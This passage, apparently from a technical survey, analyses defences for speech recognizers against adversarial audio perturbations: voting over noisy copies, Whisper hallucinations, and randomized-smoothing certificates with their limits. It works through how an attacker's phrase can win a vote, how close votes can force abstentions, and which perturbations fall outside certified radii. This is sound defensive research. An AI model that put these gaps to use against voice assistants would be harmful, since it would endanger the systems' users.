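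Better timings on clean recordings may not help a defense that adds noise, because timings from both attention and CTC remain vulnerable to noise, according to *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech*. NIST's manual describes timings as optional in ROVER, which uses them "if available" and only when the user asks for them. Without them, ROVER aligns by the words alone, which should work well as long as most copies agree on most words. A defender can also cut a long recording at its pauses before adding noise and vote on each piece separately, so that an alignment error in one piece cannot affect the next.

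### Recognizers that invent text

Whisper sometimes writes fluent text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, more often in recordings with long pauses. A word vote removes invented text that differs from copy to copy, because each invented word gets only one vote and most of the other copies have no word in that position. If most copies contain the same invented text, the vote keeps it.

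Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on about 301,000 clips without speech, including white noise and silence, and got text from 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of these outputs, and the ten most common outputs made up over half. They did not study voting, but if a recording has a long pause, the defender's noise fills that pause in every copy, and their transcripts may well agree on "thank you".

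Whisper can also get stuck repeating a phrase. If only a few copies do this, ROVER removes the repetitions, because it adds a slot for each extra word and null gets the most votes in those slots. Some repetitions remain in the combined transcript when most copies have them.

The most effective single remedy that Barański and colleagues tested was to send Whisper only the stretches of audio that contain speech. Detecting those stretches with Silero VAD lowered the WER from 104.8% to 8.0% on speech with long non-speech sounds added. Also removing repetitions and a list of commonly invented phrases lowered it to 6.5%. A defender could run the detector before adding noise and remove the listed phrases after the vote, but the detector is another network that an attacker could target.

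*Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) shows how invented text can survive a vote between different recognizers. Voting between the two strongest systems passed eight of nine acceptance tests. It failed the test for invented text because, on a handful of 500 clips, the second system wrote words where the first had correctly written nothing. The vote passed all nine after the developers added a rule that suppresses the output whenever the strongest system detects silence. They found this rule after seeing the failures, so it still needs a fresh test.

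### Combining different recognizers

Recent work on combining transcripts mostly uses several recognizers, which addresses the problem of shared errors. López and Luque (2026), in *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026*, combined seven recognizers to transcribe interviews with elderly people in rural Spain. They aligned every transcript with that of the best single system, took a majority vote on each word, and used the best system's word to break ties. This cut the WER from 38.2% to 36.3%. Adding a recognizer that tended to make different errors helped even if its WER was up to 10 points worse than that of the best system. They also preferred an odd number of recognizers, which produces fewer ties.

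A defender could apply this idea by sending eight noisy copies to each of two recognizers instead of 16 to one. An error that one recognizer regularly makes would then need some support from the other to appear in the final transcript. The attacker would also have to find a perturbation that works on both. The defender would have to run a second model and fine-tune either one if it handles noise poorly.

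Using a language model to write the final transcript has been less successful. The KIT team trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to reconstruct the correct text from the outputs of several recognizers, but the result was no better than the individual recognizers. Unlike vote counting, a language model may also replace an odd but correct word with a more likely one that none of the transcripts contained.

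## What can be proved when the output is a word sequence

Testing shows how a defense performs against the attacks that were tried. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change a stated property of the output, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomized smoothing provides such proofs for classifiers, where the property is the label. For a speech recognizer, the defender must first choose which property of the word sequence to certify.

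### The theorem for classifiers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result on which most later work relies. Take any classifier f, and add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every sample of a recording x. Let A be the label that f gives most often to the noisy copies, pA its probability, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier returns A for x. It also returns A for x + δ whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below

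R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. With only two labels, pB is 1 − pA, and the radius simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If 90% of noisy copies get label A, R is about 1.28σ.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and f gives label A to a share p of that cloud. A perturbation moves the whole cloud by δ. In the worst case, f is any function whose region labeled A contains as little of the shifted cloud as possible while still containing a share p of the original cloud.

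At any point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original cloud is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The opponent should therefore build the region from the points that lie farthest back, where the ratio is smallest, and stop when it contains a share p of the original cloud. Swapping some of these points for others farther forward, with the same share of the original cloud, would only bring in more of the shifted one. (This is the idea of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell two distributions apart.)

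The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) in front of x. The perturbation moves the center of the cloud toward that boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the share of the shifted cloud that gets label A is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

The guaranteed share of copies with label A is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). If p is 0.9, a perturbation of size σ leaves at least 61% of the copies with label A, and one of size 1.28σ could reduce the share to 50%.

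Only one of the recording's 160,000 dimensions matters in this argument. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can include a filter, a fine-tuned network or a volume adjustment, as long as these come after the noise. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can prove a larger radius from the label probabilities alone. Real recognizers are unlikely to be the worst case, so they probably withstand perturbations somewhat larger than R.

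### From a label to a sentence

Olivier and Raj apply the theorem to speech by reducing transcription to binary classification. They fix a sentence s and a tolerance k, and check whether the transcript of the noisy audio has a WER below k when s is the reference. If this happens with probability p > ½, it still happens with probability above ½ under every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

To prove this, let h(z) be 1 if the recognizer's transcript of z has a WER below k against s, and 0 otherwise. Then h is a two-label classifier that gives label 1 to a share p of the noisy copies of x. By the bound above, it gives label 1 to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the noisy copies of x + δ. If ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p), the argument of the outer Φ is positive, so this share is above one half.

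To compute a certificate, the defender adapts the algorithm that Cohen and colleagues devised for classifiers:

1. Choose k, σ and a failure level α, such as 0.001.
2. Transcribe a few noisy copies, such as 16, and combine them with ROVER, the word-by-word vote, to get s.
3. Transcribe n fresh noisy copies and count how many have a WER below k against s.
4. Use the count to compute a lower limit on p that is wrong with probability at most α. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard exact calculation for proportions, gives such a limit.
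5. If the limit is above ½, return s and R. Otherwise abstain.

The copies in step 3 must be new because s tends to be closer to the transcripts used to produce it than to new ones. ROVER's practical limit of about 50 copies doesn't apply to step 3, which only compares each transcript with s.

Suppose s has 20 words and k is 25%, which allows up to four edits. If 950 of 1,000 fresh transcripts pass, the lower limit on p is about 0.925 and R is about 1.44σ.

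A stricter tolerance gives a smaller radius. The table shows the rough trade-off for a 20-word sentence, assuming that s is correct, word errors are independent, and the defender knows p exactly. The two WERs are from the fine-tuned DeepSpeech2 at σ = 0.01 and Whisper large-v3 at 10 dB.

| Edits allowed | R at 11% WER | R at 5% WER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | none | 0.63σ |
| 2 | 0.30σ | 1.44σ |
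| 3 | 0.95σ | 2.15σ |
| 4 | 1.55σ | 2.79σ |

Neither recognizer can certify the exact sentence, because fewer than half of the noisy transcripts match it completely. Real errors cluster in difficult recordings, so the radius would vary considerably between recordings.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers a single noisy transcript, but the defense returns the result of a vote. Even if most noisy transcripts are close to s, the voted sentence can be much further away. Suppose the speaker said "turn the kitchen lights off", the attacker wants "leave all garage doors open", and the noisy copies of the attacked recording give these transcripts:

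- leave the kitchen lights off
- turn all kitchen lights off
- turn the garage lights off
- leave all garage doors open
- leave all garage doors open

The first three are each one edit from what the speaker said, so they pass at a tolerance of 25%. But each error matches a word in the attacker's phrase, so "leave", "all" and "garage" each win by three votes to two. ROVER returns "leave all garage lights off", which has a WER of 60%.

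The wording of the paper by Olivier and Raj hides this gap. Their Proposition 1 concerns the probability that one run of the randomized recognizer stays close to s, and the proof supports it. Their Proposition 3 states that if the algorithm returns a transcript and a radius, "the model predicts" that transcript within the tolerance throughout the radius. A reader would naturally take "the model" to mean the complete defense, including the vote, which the proof does not cover. If it means one noisy run, the prediction holds only with probability above one half. (Proposition 3 also changes "below k" to "at most k", which makes a difference when a transcript falls exactly on the threshold.)

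The certificate also doesn't guarantee that s is what the speaker said. If the recognizer transcribes "kitchen" as "chicken" in nearly every noisy copy of "turn the kitchen lights off", the defender can certify "turn the chicken lights off". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about classifiers. A certificate measures the distance to an input that would get a different label, and an attacked input can also have a certificate. Their example is a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input, so it certifies everything but has low accuracy.

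The theorem also applies when the defender certifies a recording that an attacker has already changed. If the perturbation is smaller than R, more than half of the noisy transcripts of the original recording would also be within k of s. An attacker's phrase can therefore get a certificate only if the perturbation is at least R or if the original recording would have given nearly the same phrase. But attacks usually exceed R. At σ = 0.02, even a radius of 2.46σ is only 0.05, while the 27 dB perturbation in the 10-second example has a norm of 1.0.

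In tests, researchers know what the speaker said, so they can avoid the problem of a wrong s by using the correct sentence as s and certifying the WER against it directly. Cullen and colleagues also advise showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker who knows the radius can skip searching within it.

### Certifying the transcript that the defender returns

The theorem can cover the vote itself if the 16 noisy copies are joined end to end and treated as one long recording. The ROVER output is a function of this recording, and every sample still has its own independent Gaussian noise. The attacker's perturbation now occurs 16 times, so its norm is √16 = 4 times as large. The radius is therefore divided by 4, giving σΦ⁻¹(p)/4, where p is the probability that a 16-copy vote comes within k of s.

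For this radius to match that of a single transcript, Φ⁻¹(p) has to be four times as large. If 70% of single transcripts pass, 98.2% of the votes would have to pass. If 90% of single transcripts pass, fewer than one vote in six million could fail, and no practical number of samples could establish a failure rate that low. Each sample also takes 16 runs of the recognizer.

In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) instead change what the defender returns. Their method applies to any output with a suitable measure of distance. For transcripts, a ball of radius r around a sentence z is the set of all sentences within r edits of z. The defender returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the transcripts of the noisy audio.

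To see why this output is stable, let z be the sentence returned for the original recording and z′ the one returned for the attacked recording. Suppose a ball of radius r around z contains more than half of the noisy transcripts of the attacked recording. Since z′ is the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of those transcripts, that ball has radius at most r. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one transcript is in both balls. That transcript is within r of both z and z′, so by the triangle inequality z and z′ are at most 2r apart.

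The defender does not have the attacked recording, so they have to find r from the original. For the guarantee to hold against perturbations of up to σ, the ball around z must contain more than Φ(1), or about 84%, of the original's noisy transcripts. By the same bound as before, it will then contain more than half of the attacked recording's noisy transcripts.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. (The earlier voting method similarly selects the transcript with the smallest total distance, but a few outlying transcripts affect a total more than a median.) The resulting ball's radius can be up to twice the smallest possible, which weakens the guarantee from 2r to 3r. With their usual safety margin for sampling error, the ball must contain about 87% of the noisy transcripts instead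 of 84%, plus a small allowance that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

For a 20-word sentence, if the required share of noisy transcripts lies within one edit of the returned sentence, a perturbation of size σ can change the returned sentence by at most three edits. If that share lies only within three edits, the limit is nine, almost half the sentence. In the second case, Olivier and Raj's certificate would give a limit of three edits, but it would hold only for more than half of individual noisy transcripts. They mention center smoothing but leave open whether it would give a tighter bound.

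Kumar and Goldstein mention speech recognition as a possible use but tested only image models. For a face detector, the median guarantee over 50 images was that the box drawn around the face would overlap the original box by at least 80%, even with perturbations of size 2σ. They used 5,000 samples to choose the box and 10,000 to certify it. With their settings, certifying at 2σ takes at least 9,400 samples, because with fewer the allowance for sampling error pushes the required share above 100%.

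### Which distances qualify

Kumar and Goldstein's proof of center smoothing requires the distance between outputs to be symmetric and to satisfy the triangle inequality. Symmetry means that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and the triangle inequality means that going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly. Unlike a metric, the distance can be zero between different outputs, so a defender can ignore capital letters or treat "5 mg" and "five milligrams" as the same text.

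The number of word edits has both properties, as does the number of character edits. Reversing every edit turns b back into a in the same number of edits, since an insertion becomes a deletion and vice versa. Editing a into b and then b into c is one way of getting from a to c, so the shortest way cannot take more edits.

WER has neither property, because it divides by the length of the reference. In the earlier example, "cold foam on the road" scored 250% against "call home", but the reverse comparison gives only 100%. The triangle inequality fails too:

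| Transcript | Reference | Edits | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen lights on | kitchen lights off | 1 | 33% |
| kitchen lights off | lights off | 1 | 50% |
| kitchen lights on | lights off | 2 | 100% |

The first two steps add up to 83%, which is less than the 100% for the direct comparison.

Dividing by the length of the longer sentence makes the measure symmetric, but it still violates the triangle inequality. "Lights off" and "off lights" are two edits apart, or 100%. Each is one edit from "lights off lights", or 33%, so those two distances add up to only 67%. The simplest solution is to count edits throughout the proof and divide by the length of the returned sentence at the end.

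Kumar and Goldstein also allow some distances that violate symmetry or the triangle inequality. The defender can make an asymmetric distance symmetric by taking the larger of its values in the two directions. If the distance between two outputs is never more than γ times the sum of their distances to any third output, the proof still works with a weaker bound. Cosine distance, often used to compare documents, satisfies this with γ = 2, which loosens the bound from 3r to 10r in the version of center smoothing for large outputs. Olivier and Raj's threshold certificate needs none of these properties because it uses WER only to decide whether each transcript passes or fails.

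### Certifying a yes-or-no property

The same proof works for any property that a transcript either has or lacks, with h(z) set to 1 if the transcript of z has the property and 0 otherwise. If a share p > ½ of the transcripts of the noisy audio have the property, more than half still have it under any perturbation of the audio with ℓ₂ norm below σΦ⁻¹(p).

For a voice assistant, the property could be that the transcript does not contain "unlock the door". Suppose 998 of 1,000 noisy transcripts lack the phrase. At a failure level of 0.001, the lower limit on p is about 0.989 and R is about 2.28σ. No perturbation smaller than R can put the phrase into half of the noisy transcripts, however much it changes the other words. A property like this can be much more stable than the whole sentence.

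It also removes the gap between a single transcript and the vote, as long as the assistant decides by voting on the property. But the theorem describes a vote over infinitely many copies, and a real assistant might use 16. A perturbation just below R can leave the share only slightly above half, which makes a vote over 16 copies close to a coin toss. Cohen and colleagues note that their classifier abstains when a vote is too close, so an attacker could use such perturbations to make it abstain often.

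A defender can prevent this by requiring a larger share of the copies to survive. For a share of at least q, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). If p is 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ when half of the copies must survive, but only 1.04σ when 90% must. With the 90% requirement, a vote over 16 copies would be wrong or tied less than once in 10,000 votes.

The defender could also certify each word of s separately, using the property that the noisy transcript contains that word. For 20 words, a total failure level of 0.001 leaves each word a level of 0.00005. With 1,000 copies in full agreement, this reduces the radius only from 2.46σ to 2.33σ. Words without enough agreement would get no certificate, and a display could mark them as uncertain. But even if every word has a certificate, the words may not all occur in the same transcript or in the right order. Kumar and Goldstein describe a similar difficulty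 with certifying an image one pixel at a time, where the uncertainty accumulates and some pixels remain ambiguous.

### How many noisy copies a certificate takes

Even if every noisy copy agrees, the number of copies limits the radius. If the true probability is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ. At failure level α, unanimous agreement therefore shows only that p is at least α^(1/n), and R cannot exceed

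σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The table gives this maximum for α = 0.001, along with the radius when about 5% of the copies disagree (one of the 16 in the first row).

| Noisy copies | R if all agree | R if about 5% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.38σ | 0.13σ |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.01σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.44σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.58σ |

With 16 copies, two disagreements are enough to prevent any certificate at this failure level. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies increases the radius R by 30% if all copies agree and by about 10% if 5% disagree. With 5% disagreement, R cannot exceed 1.64σ, however many copies are used. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take more than 200,000 copies, even if all of them agreed.

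A failure level of 0.001 means that bad luck in the sampling produces a false certificate with probability at most 1 in 1,000. It does not measure how often attacks succeed. Lowering the level shrinks the certified radius only slightly. With 1,000 copies in full agreement, a level of one in a million still allows a radius of 2.21σ. But the calculation assumes exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) presents a simple classifier for which ordinary computer rounding leads to wrong certificates, and proposes a corrected procedure.

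Olivier and Raj certified no transcripts. They wrote that useful certificates need tens of thousands of copies of each sentence, too many to run in a reasonable time on their one graphics card. Ten thousand copies of a 10-second recording amount to almost 28 hours of audio. A recognizer that runs 100 times faster than real time would transcribe them in about 17 minutes, or 1,000 copies in less than two minutes. Both are too slow for a voice assistant, but a study of 100 recordings with 1,000 copies each would take under three hours. Several cards can also share the work, since the copies are independent. Their judgment therefore seems too pessimistic for research today, particularly since the maximum radius with 1,000 copies is already 77% of the maximum with 10,000.

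### Certificates for newer generative models

Nobody appears to have published certificates for speech transcripts since then, but other researchers have certified properties of generated outputs. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add noise to an image, let a model answer a question about it, and have a second model classify each answer. The classes can be harmful and harmless, a robot's possible actions, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The theorem then applies to the classes. A voice assistant with a fixed set of commands could use it the same way.

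The second model can make mistakes. If it errs with probability e and accepts a share q of the answers, Seferis and colleagues estimate the true share as

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If q is 90% and e is 5%, p is 94%. They conclude that if e is unknown but below one half, q is a safe lower estimate of p. This holds only if the judge errs equally often in both directions. Suppose half of the answers are harmless and the judge accepts all of those, but also accepts 40% of the harmful ones. It then accepts 70% of all answers, although only 50% are harmless. A defender can avoid the problem by certifying the judge's verdict, but the certificate then guarantees only that the verdict stays the same. The problem doesn't arise when checking a transcript for an exact phrase, because that needs no judge.

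Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) come closer to speech recognition in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*. They study voice agents that listen and speak at the same time, and an external judge sorts each spoken response into one of a fixed set of classes. With σ = 0.25, 1,000 noise draws and a failure level of 0.001, the largest radius they could certify is 0.616 (the 2.46σ in the table). They certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5.

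These radii are not comparable with those for recordings, because the noise is added to the model's internal representation of the sound. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) notes more generally that a certificate applies to the space where the defender adds the noise. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that they can certify only against perturbations much weaker than the attacks they tested. The version they propose to deploy adds no noise while running, so the certificate does not cover it and its good results under attack are empirical.

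## How large the certified perturbation is in audible terms

Converting a certified radius such as 2.33σ to a signal-to-noise ratio shows whether anyone could hear a perturbation of that size, which is hard to tell from the radius alone. It also allows a direct comparison with attacks. The perturbations that a certificate covers are far quieter than most published attacks.

### From a radius to decibels

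The certified SNR is the SNR of a perturbation whose L2 norm equals the certified radius R. The certificate covers all quieter perturbations, so a lower certified SNR is better for the defender.

The radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), and the norm of the defender's noise is about σ√n. Dividing the second by the first cancels σ, so R is smaller than the noise by a factor of √n / Φ⁻¹(p). In decibels:

certified SNR = noise SNR + 20·log₁₀(√n / Φ⁻¹(p))

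In the 10-second recording, √n is 400. If p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the second term is about 45 dB. With σ = 0.02, the noise is at 9 dB SNR, R is about 0.047, and the certified SNR is about 54 dB. The 27 dB perturbation that succeeded against an undefended DeepSpeech2 has a norm of 1.0, about 22 times R.

The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels. These figures are arithmetic for the example recording, not measurements.

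| Defender's noise | σ | R at p = 0.99 | Certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 dB | 0.01 | 0.023 | 60 dB |
| 9 dB | 0.02 | 0.047 | 54 dB |
| 0 dB | 0.056 | 0.13 | 45 dB |
| −18 dB | 0.43 | 1.0 | 27 dB |

To cover the 27 dB attack, the defender would need noise about 18 dB louder than the speech. Whisper large-v3 already has a WER of 15% when white noise is only as loud as the speech. The table also makes loud noise look more effective than it is, because p falls as the noise makes the transcripts less consistent.

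Olivier and Raj put the limit of what a person would typically notice at an SNR of 20 to 25 dB. A certificate at 54 dB therefore leaves a gap of about 30 dB in which perturbations are too loud to be certified but would typically go unnoticed. Such a certificate still rules out some attacks. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) reports an error rate of 99.2% on a model that identifies speakers, using perturbations with an SNR of up to 57.2 dB. But if 57 dB no longer works, an attacker can make the perturbation louder, and at 40 dB a listener would still typically not notice it.

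The factor √n makes the certified perturbation so quiet, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation into one direction while the defender has to spread noise over all 160,000. More computation hardly helps. If every noisy copy agrees, going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies lowers the certified SNR in the example from 53 to 51 dB. Reaching 27 dB at the same noise level would take a radius of 50σ, and certifying that radius would take over 10^500 copies.

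Certificates for whole sentences have similar levels. In the earlier example of a 20-word sentence with four edits allowed, the radius was 1.55σ for the fine-tuned DeepSpeech2 at σ = 0.01 and 2.79σ for Whisper large-v3 at 10 dB. For a 10-second sentence, these radii correspond to about 63 dB and 53 dB.

The same numbers give reason to doubt a common explanation of why smoothing works. Olivier and Raj point out that noisy copies of the original and attacked recordings have almost the same distribution when σ is much larger than ‖δ‖₂, and they argue that this carries over from classifiers to speech. But in the example, ‖δ‖₂ is 50 times σ at 27 dB and 20 times σ at 35 dB. The two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, so a worst-case recognizer could tell them apart almost every time. Any protection the noise gives against such attacks must come from how real recognizers behave, which only testing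 can establish.

Longer recordings raise the certified SNR, so the certificate covers only quieter perturbations relative to the speech. With noise at 9 dB and p = 0.99, the certified SNR is 44 dB for one second of speech, 54 dB for 10 seconds and 64 dB for 100 seconds. A defender could cut a long recording into short pieces and certify each one, but the recognizer would then have less context and p would probably fall.

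### Certificates for keywords and everyday sounds

Measured certificates for audio are rare. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* reports some for two tasks with fixed labels. One is sorting one-second Speech Commands clips into 12 classes, and the other is identifying environmental sounds in five-second ESC-50 clips. The researchers chose each label using 100 noisy copies of the clip and certified it using 10,000 more, at a failure level of 0.001. The accuracy in the table is the share of clips that got the correct label and a certified radius above zero.

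| σ | Median R, both tasks | Keywords: accuracy | Keywords: median certified SNR | Sounds: accuracy | Sounds: median certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.0080 | 92.3% | 84.0 dB | 68.7% | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.0160 | 92.6% | 78.0 dB | 68.5% | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.0320 | 92.7% | 71.9 dB | 68.2% | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.0640 | 92.1% | 65.9 dB | 65.5% | 72.9 dB |

Even the best of these figures, 66 dB, means a perturbation 12 dB quieter than the 54 dB one in the worked example, mainly because the added noise was so weak. The researchers scaled every clip to a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1, instead of 0.056, which puts noise of σ = 0.02 34 dB below the sound. Keyword accuracy hardly changed across the noise levels tested, so the classifier could probably have tolerated much more. With noise 9 dB below the sound, the best certified SNR for a one-second clip would be about 41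 dB, if the classifier still gave all 10,000 noisy copies the same label.

The median radius is 3.1986σ at every noise level on both tasks, apart from rounding. This is the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify at this failure level, Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/10,000)), and it requires all 10,000 copies of a clip to get the same label. At least half of the clips behind each median met that condition. Any classifier that did so on most clips would have the same median, so the median does not show how much larger a perturbation this classifier could have withstood.

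The certified SNRs for the two tasks differ by 7 dB at every noise level. The study correctly attributes this to different waveform energies, but the energies differ only because the clips differ in length. At an RMS of 1, a five-second clip has five times the energy of a one-second clip, and 10·log₁₀(5) is 7.0 dB. The formula above, with an RMS of 1 and the sampling ceiling, reproduces all eight certified SNRs to within 0.01 dB. Any other sounds of the same length would have given the same SNRs, provided most clips reached the ceiling.

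### What the radius is a radius of

The study's main argument is that researchers can report the same radius for three kinds of smoothing and mean different things by it.

With waveform smoothing, the defender adds noise to the audio samples, and the certificate covers small changes to them. All the decibel figures so far are for waveform smoothing.

The defender can instead add noise to the log-mel features, which are the logarithms of the energies in a mel spectrogram. The certificate then covers small changes to those logarithms, but how much a perturbation changes them depends on how loud the original sound is. If a perturbation has a hundredth of the amplitude of a loud vowel in some band, it changes the logarithm of the energy there by at most about 0.02. If the same perturbation has ten times the amplitude of the background in a pause, it changes the logarithm by about 4.6, which is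 230 times as much. A certificate on log-mel features might therefore cover the perturbation during the vowel but not during the pause.

At σ = 0.02, log-mel smoothing certified 68.4% of the environmental sounds and waveform smoothing 65.5%, but the higher figure does not mean that log-mel smoothing protects better against changes to the sound. On keywords, log-mel smoothing certified 91.6% and waveform smoothing 92.1%.

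In the third kind, the defender adds noise to the waveform and then processes the result, for example by clipping every sample to between −1 and 1. The theorem still holds and the radius still refers to changes in the original waveform, but the certificate applies to the classifier together with the clipping. If the deployed system clips in the same way, this is the certificate the defender wants. The study explains this in its theory but later says that clipping changes the set of certified perturbations, which contradicts that explanation.

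In the study's tests at σ = 0.0025, clipping lowered certified accuracy from 92.3% to 80.1% on keywords and from 68.7% to 53.7% on environmental sounds. With clipping, the distance between the processed and original audio was 272 times the size of the noise alone for keywords and 231 times for environmental sounds.

Nearly all of that comes from scaling the clips to an RMS of 1. A typical sample then lies at the clipping limit, so clipping cuts off a large part of the sound even without noise. Multiplying the reported ratios by σ gives the size of the change relative to the clip, which is 68% for keywords and 58% for environmental sounds, while the noise amounts to 0.25%. In the 10-second recording, where a typical sample is 0.056, the limit of 1 is about 18 times higher and clipping would hardly change anything. The drop in accuracy matters mainly when this scale is combined with this limit,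 so a defender who keeps recordings on their original scale can mostly ignore it.

The study also reports a ratio of about 351 for peak normalization. The study's formula rescales the noisy clip to the peak of the original. Noise this weak barely changes the peak, so the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 351 means that the clip's amplitude shrank to about an eighth of its original value, as it would if the program had set the peak to 1. The published code or a correction would show whether it did, but the figure should not count as evidence about the formula in the text.

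If the defender scales the volume before adding the noise, the attacker's perturbation can affect the volume setting. The study avoids this by calculating the setting from the clean clip, which a deployed system does not have. The problem is minor if the defender scales the whole recording to a fixed RMS and states the certificate as an SNR. Scaling two similar recordings to the same RMS does not increase the distance between them relative to their size, apart from a correction that is negligible at these levels. The recognizer also always gets noise of the same strength, which removes the usual difficulty with recording-dependent noise. This weakens the earlier objection to amplifying quiet speakers before adding the noise.

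### Certified speaker recognition

In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) certified systems that match a voice to the nearest of 1,118 enrolled speakers. They averaged the model's numerical description of the voice over up to 100,000 noisy copies and proved how large a perturbation must be to change the nearest speaker. For three-second clips at σ = 0.01, their plots of certified accuracy extend to a radius of only about 0.006. If the voice were as loud as the speech in the 10-second example, that radius would correspond to an SNR of about 66 dB.

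The method itself keeps these radii small. By Korzh and colleagues' formula, even a perfect match to one speaker's stored description gives a radius of only about 1.05σ if the next speaker's description is unrelated to it. They acknowledge that ordinary smoothing over class probabilities gives larger radii, but their method also suits systems that don't produce these probabilities. In tests, the models withstood much larger perturbations than the certificates covered, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might narrow the difference.

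They also found that certified accuracy at a given radius improved with longer clips, up to a point. But the certified perturbation can still be fewer decibels relative to the speech in a longer clip. Going from three seconds to seven raises the norm of the speech by a factor of 1.5, so the radius has to grow by the same factor to keep the certified SNR the same.

### Guarantees for every sample

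Many attacks limit the perturbation's L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one sample. If an attacker changes all n samples by ε, the L2 norm of the perturbation is ε√n. An L2 radius R therefore protects against such an attacker only up to ε = R/√n.

In the 10-second example, R/√n is 0.047/400, or about 0.00012, just under four steps on the 16-bit scale. The 27 dB PGD attack may change each sample by 0.0025, or about 82 steps. If σ and p stay the same, R does not grow with the length of the recording but √n does, so the guarantee per sample shrinks. For recordings longer than about two and a half minutes, it is less than one step, the smallest change a 16-bit file can hold.

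A defender might hope that some other noise would do better than Gaussian noise. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that no noise drawn independently for each sample can avoid the factor 1/√n. Their argument uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the samples:

1. Independent noise values partly cancel, so noise with standard deviation σ spreads the sum by only σ√n.
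2. An attacker who adds ε to every sample shifts the sum by εn, with no cancellation.
3. The shift exceeds the spread once ε is larger than about σ/√n, and the label can then change.

A certificate from smoothing has to hold for every possible classifier, including this one. Under their exact bound, with p = 0.99 and two labels, independent noise with σ = 0.02 could certify a perturbation of at most 0.00035 per sample in the 10-second recording. That is three times the Gaussian figure, but only a seventh of what is needed to cover the 27 dB attack.

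Some kinds of noise give far smaller guarantees. Uniform noise, which Rajaratnam and Kalita used to detect tampering, changes each sample by at most b. If the attacker shifts every sample slightly, at least one of the 160,000 noisy values will probably land outside its original range, and a worst-case classifier could detect that. Kumar and colleagues show that the guarantee per sample is then below 2b/n, where n is the number of samples. At σ = 0.02, this is about a seventieth of one 16-bit step.

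Using noise whose values depend on one another does not solve the problem either. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any noise distribution, certifying a fixed change per pixel for all classifiers requires the noise variance in at least 99% of pixels to grow in proportion to the number of pixels. For large images the noise eventually swamps the picture. The proof depends only on the number of dimensions, so it also applies to audio samples. Korzh and colleagues likewise write that an L∞ guarantee independent of audio length "seems unsolvable".

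These results limit what smoothing can prove, because smoothing treats the model as a black box. A proof that traced the effect of a perturbation through a particular network could in principle give a better guarantee. Cullen and colleagues judge such methods infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data because they need too much time and memory. Modern speech recognizers have complex architectures and process high-dimensional data.

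### Changes that sound small but lie outside the radius

A certified radius R covers only signals added to the samples with a norm below R. Many changes that a listener would ignore are much larger. For example, turning up the 10-second recording by 0.3% adds a signal with a norm of 0.07, which exceeds the certified radius of 0.047. Scaling every recording to a fixed RMS removes this change, but others remain.

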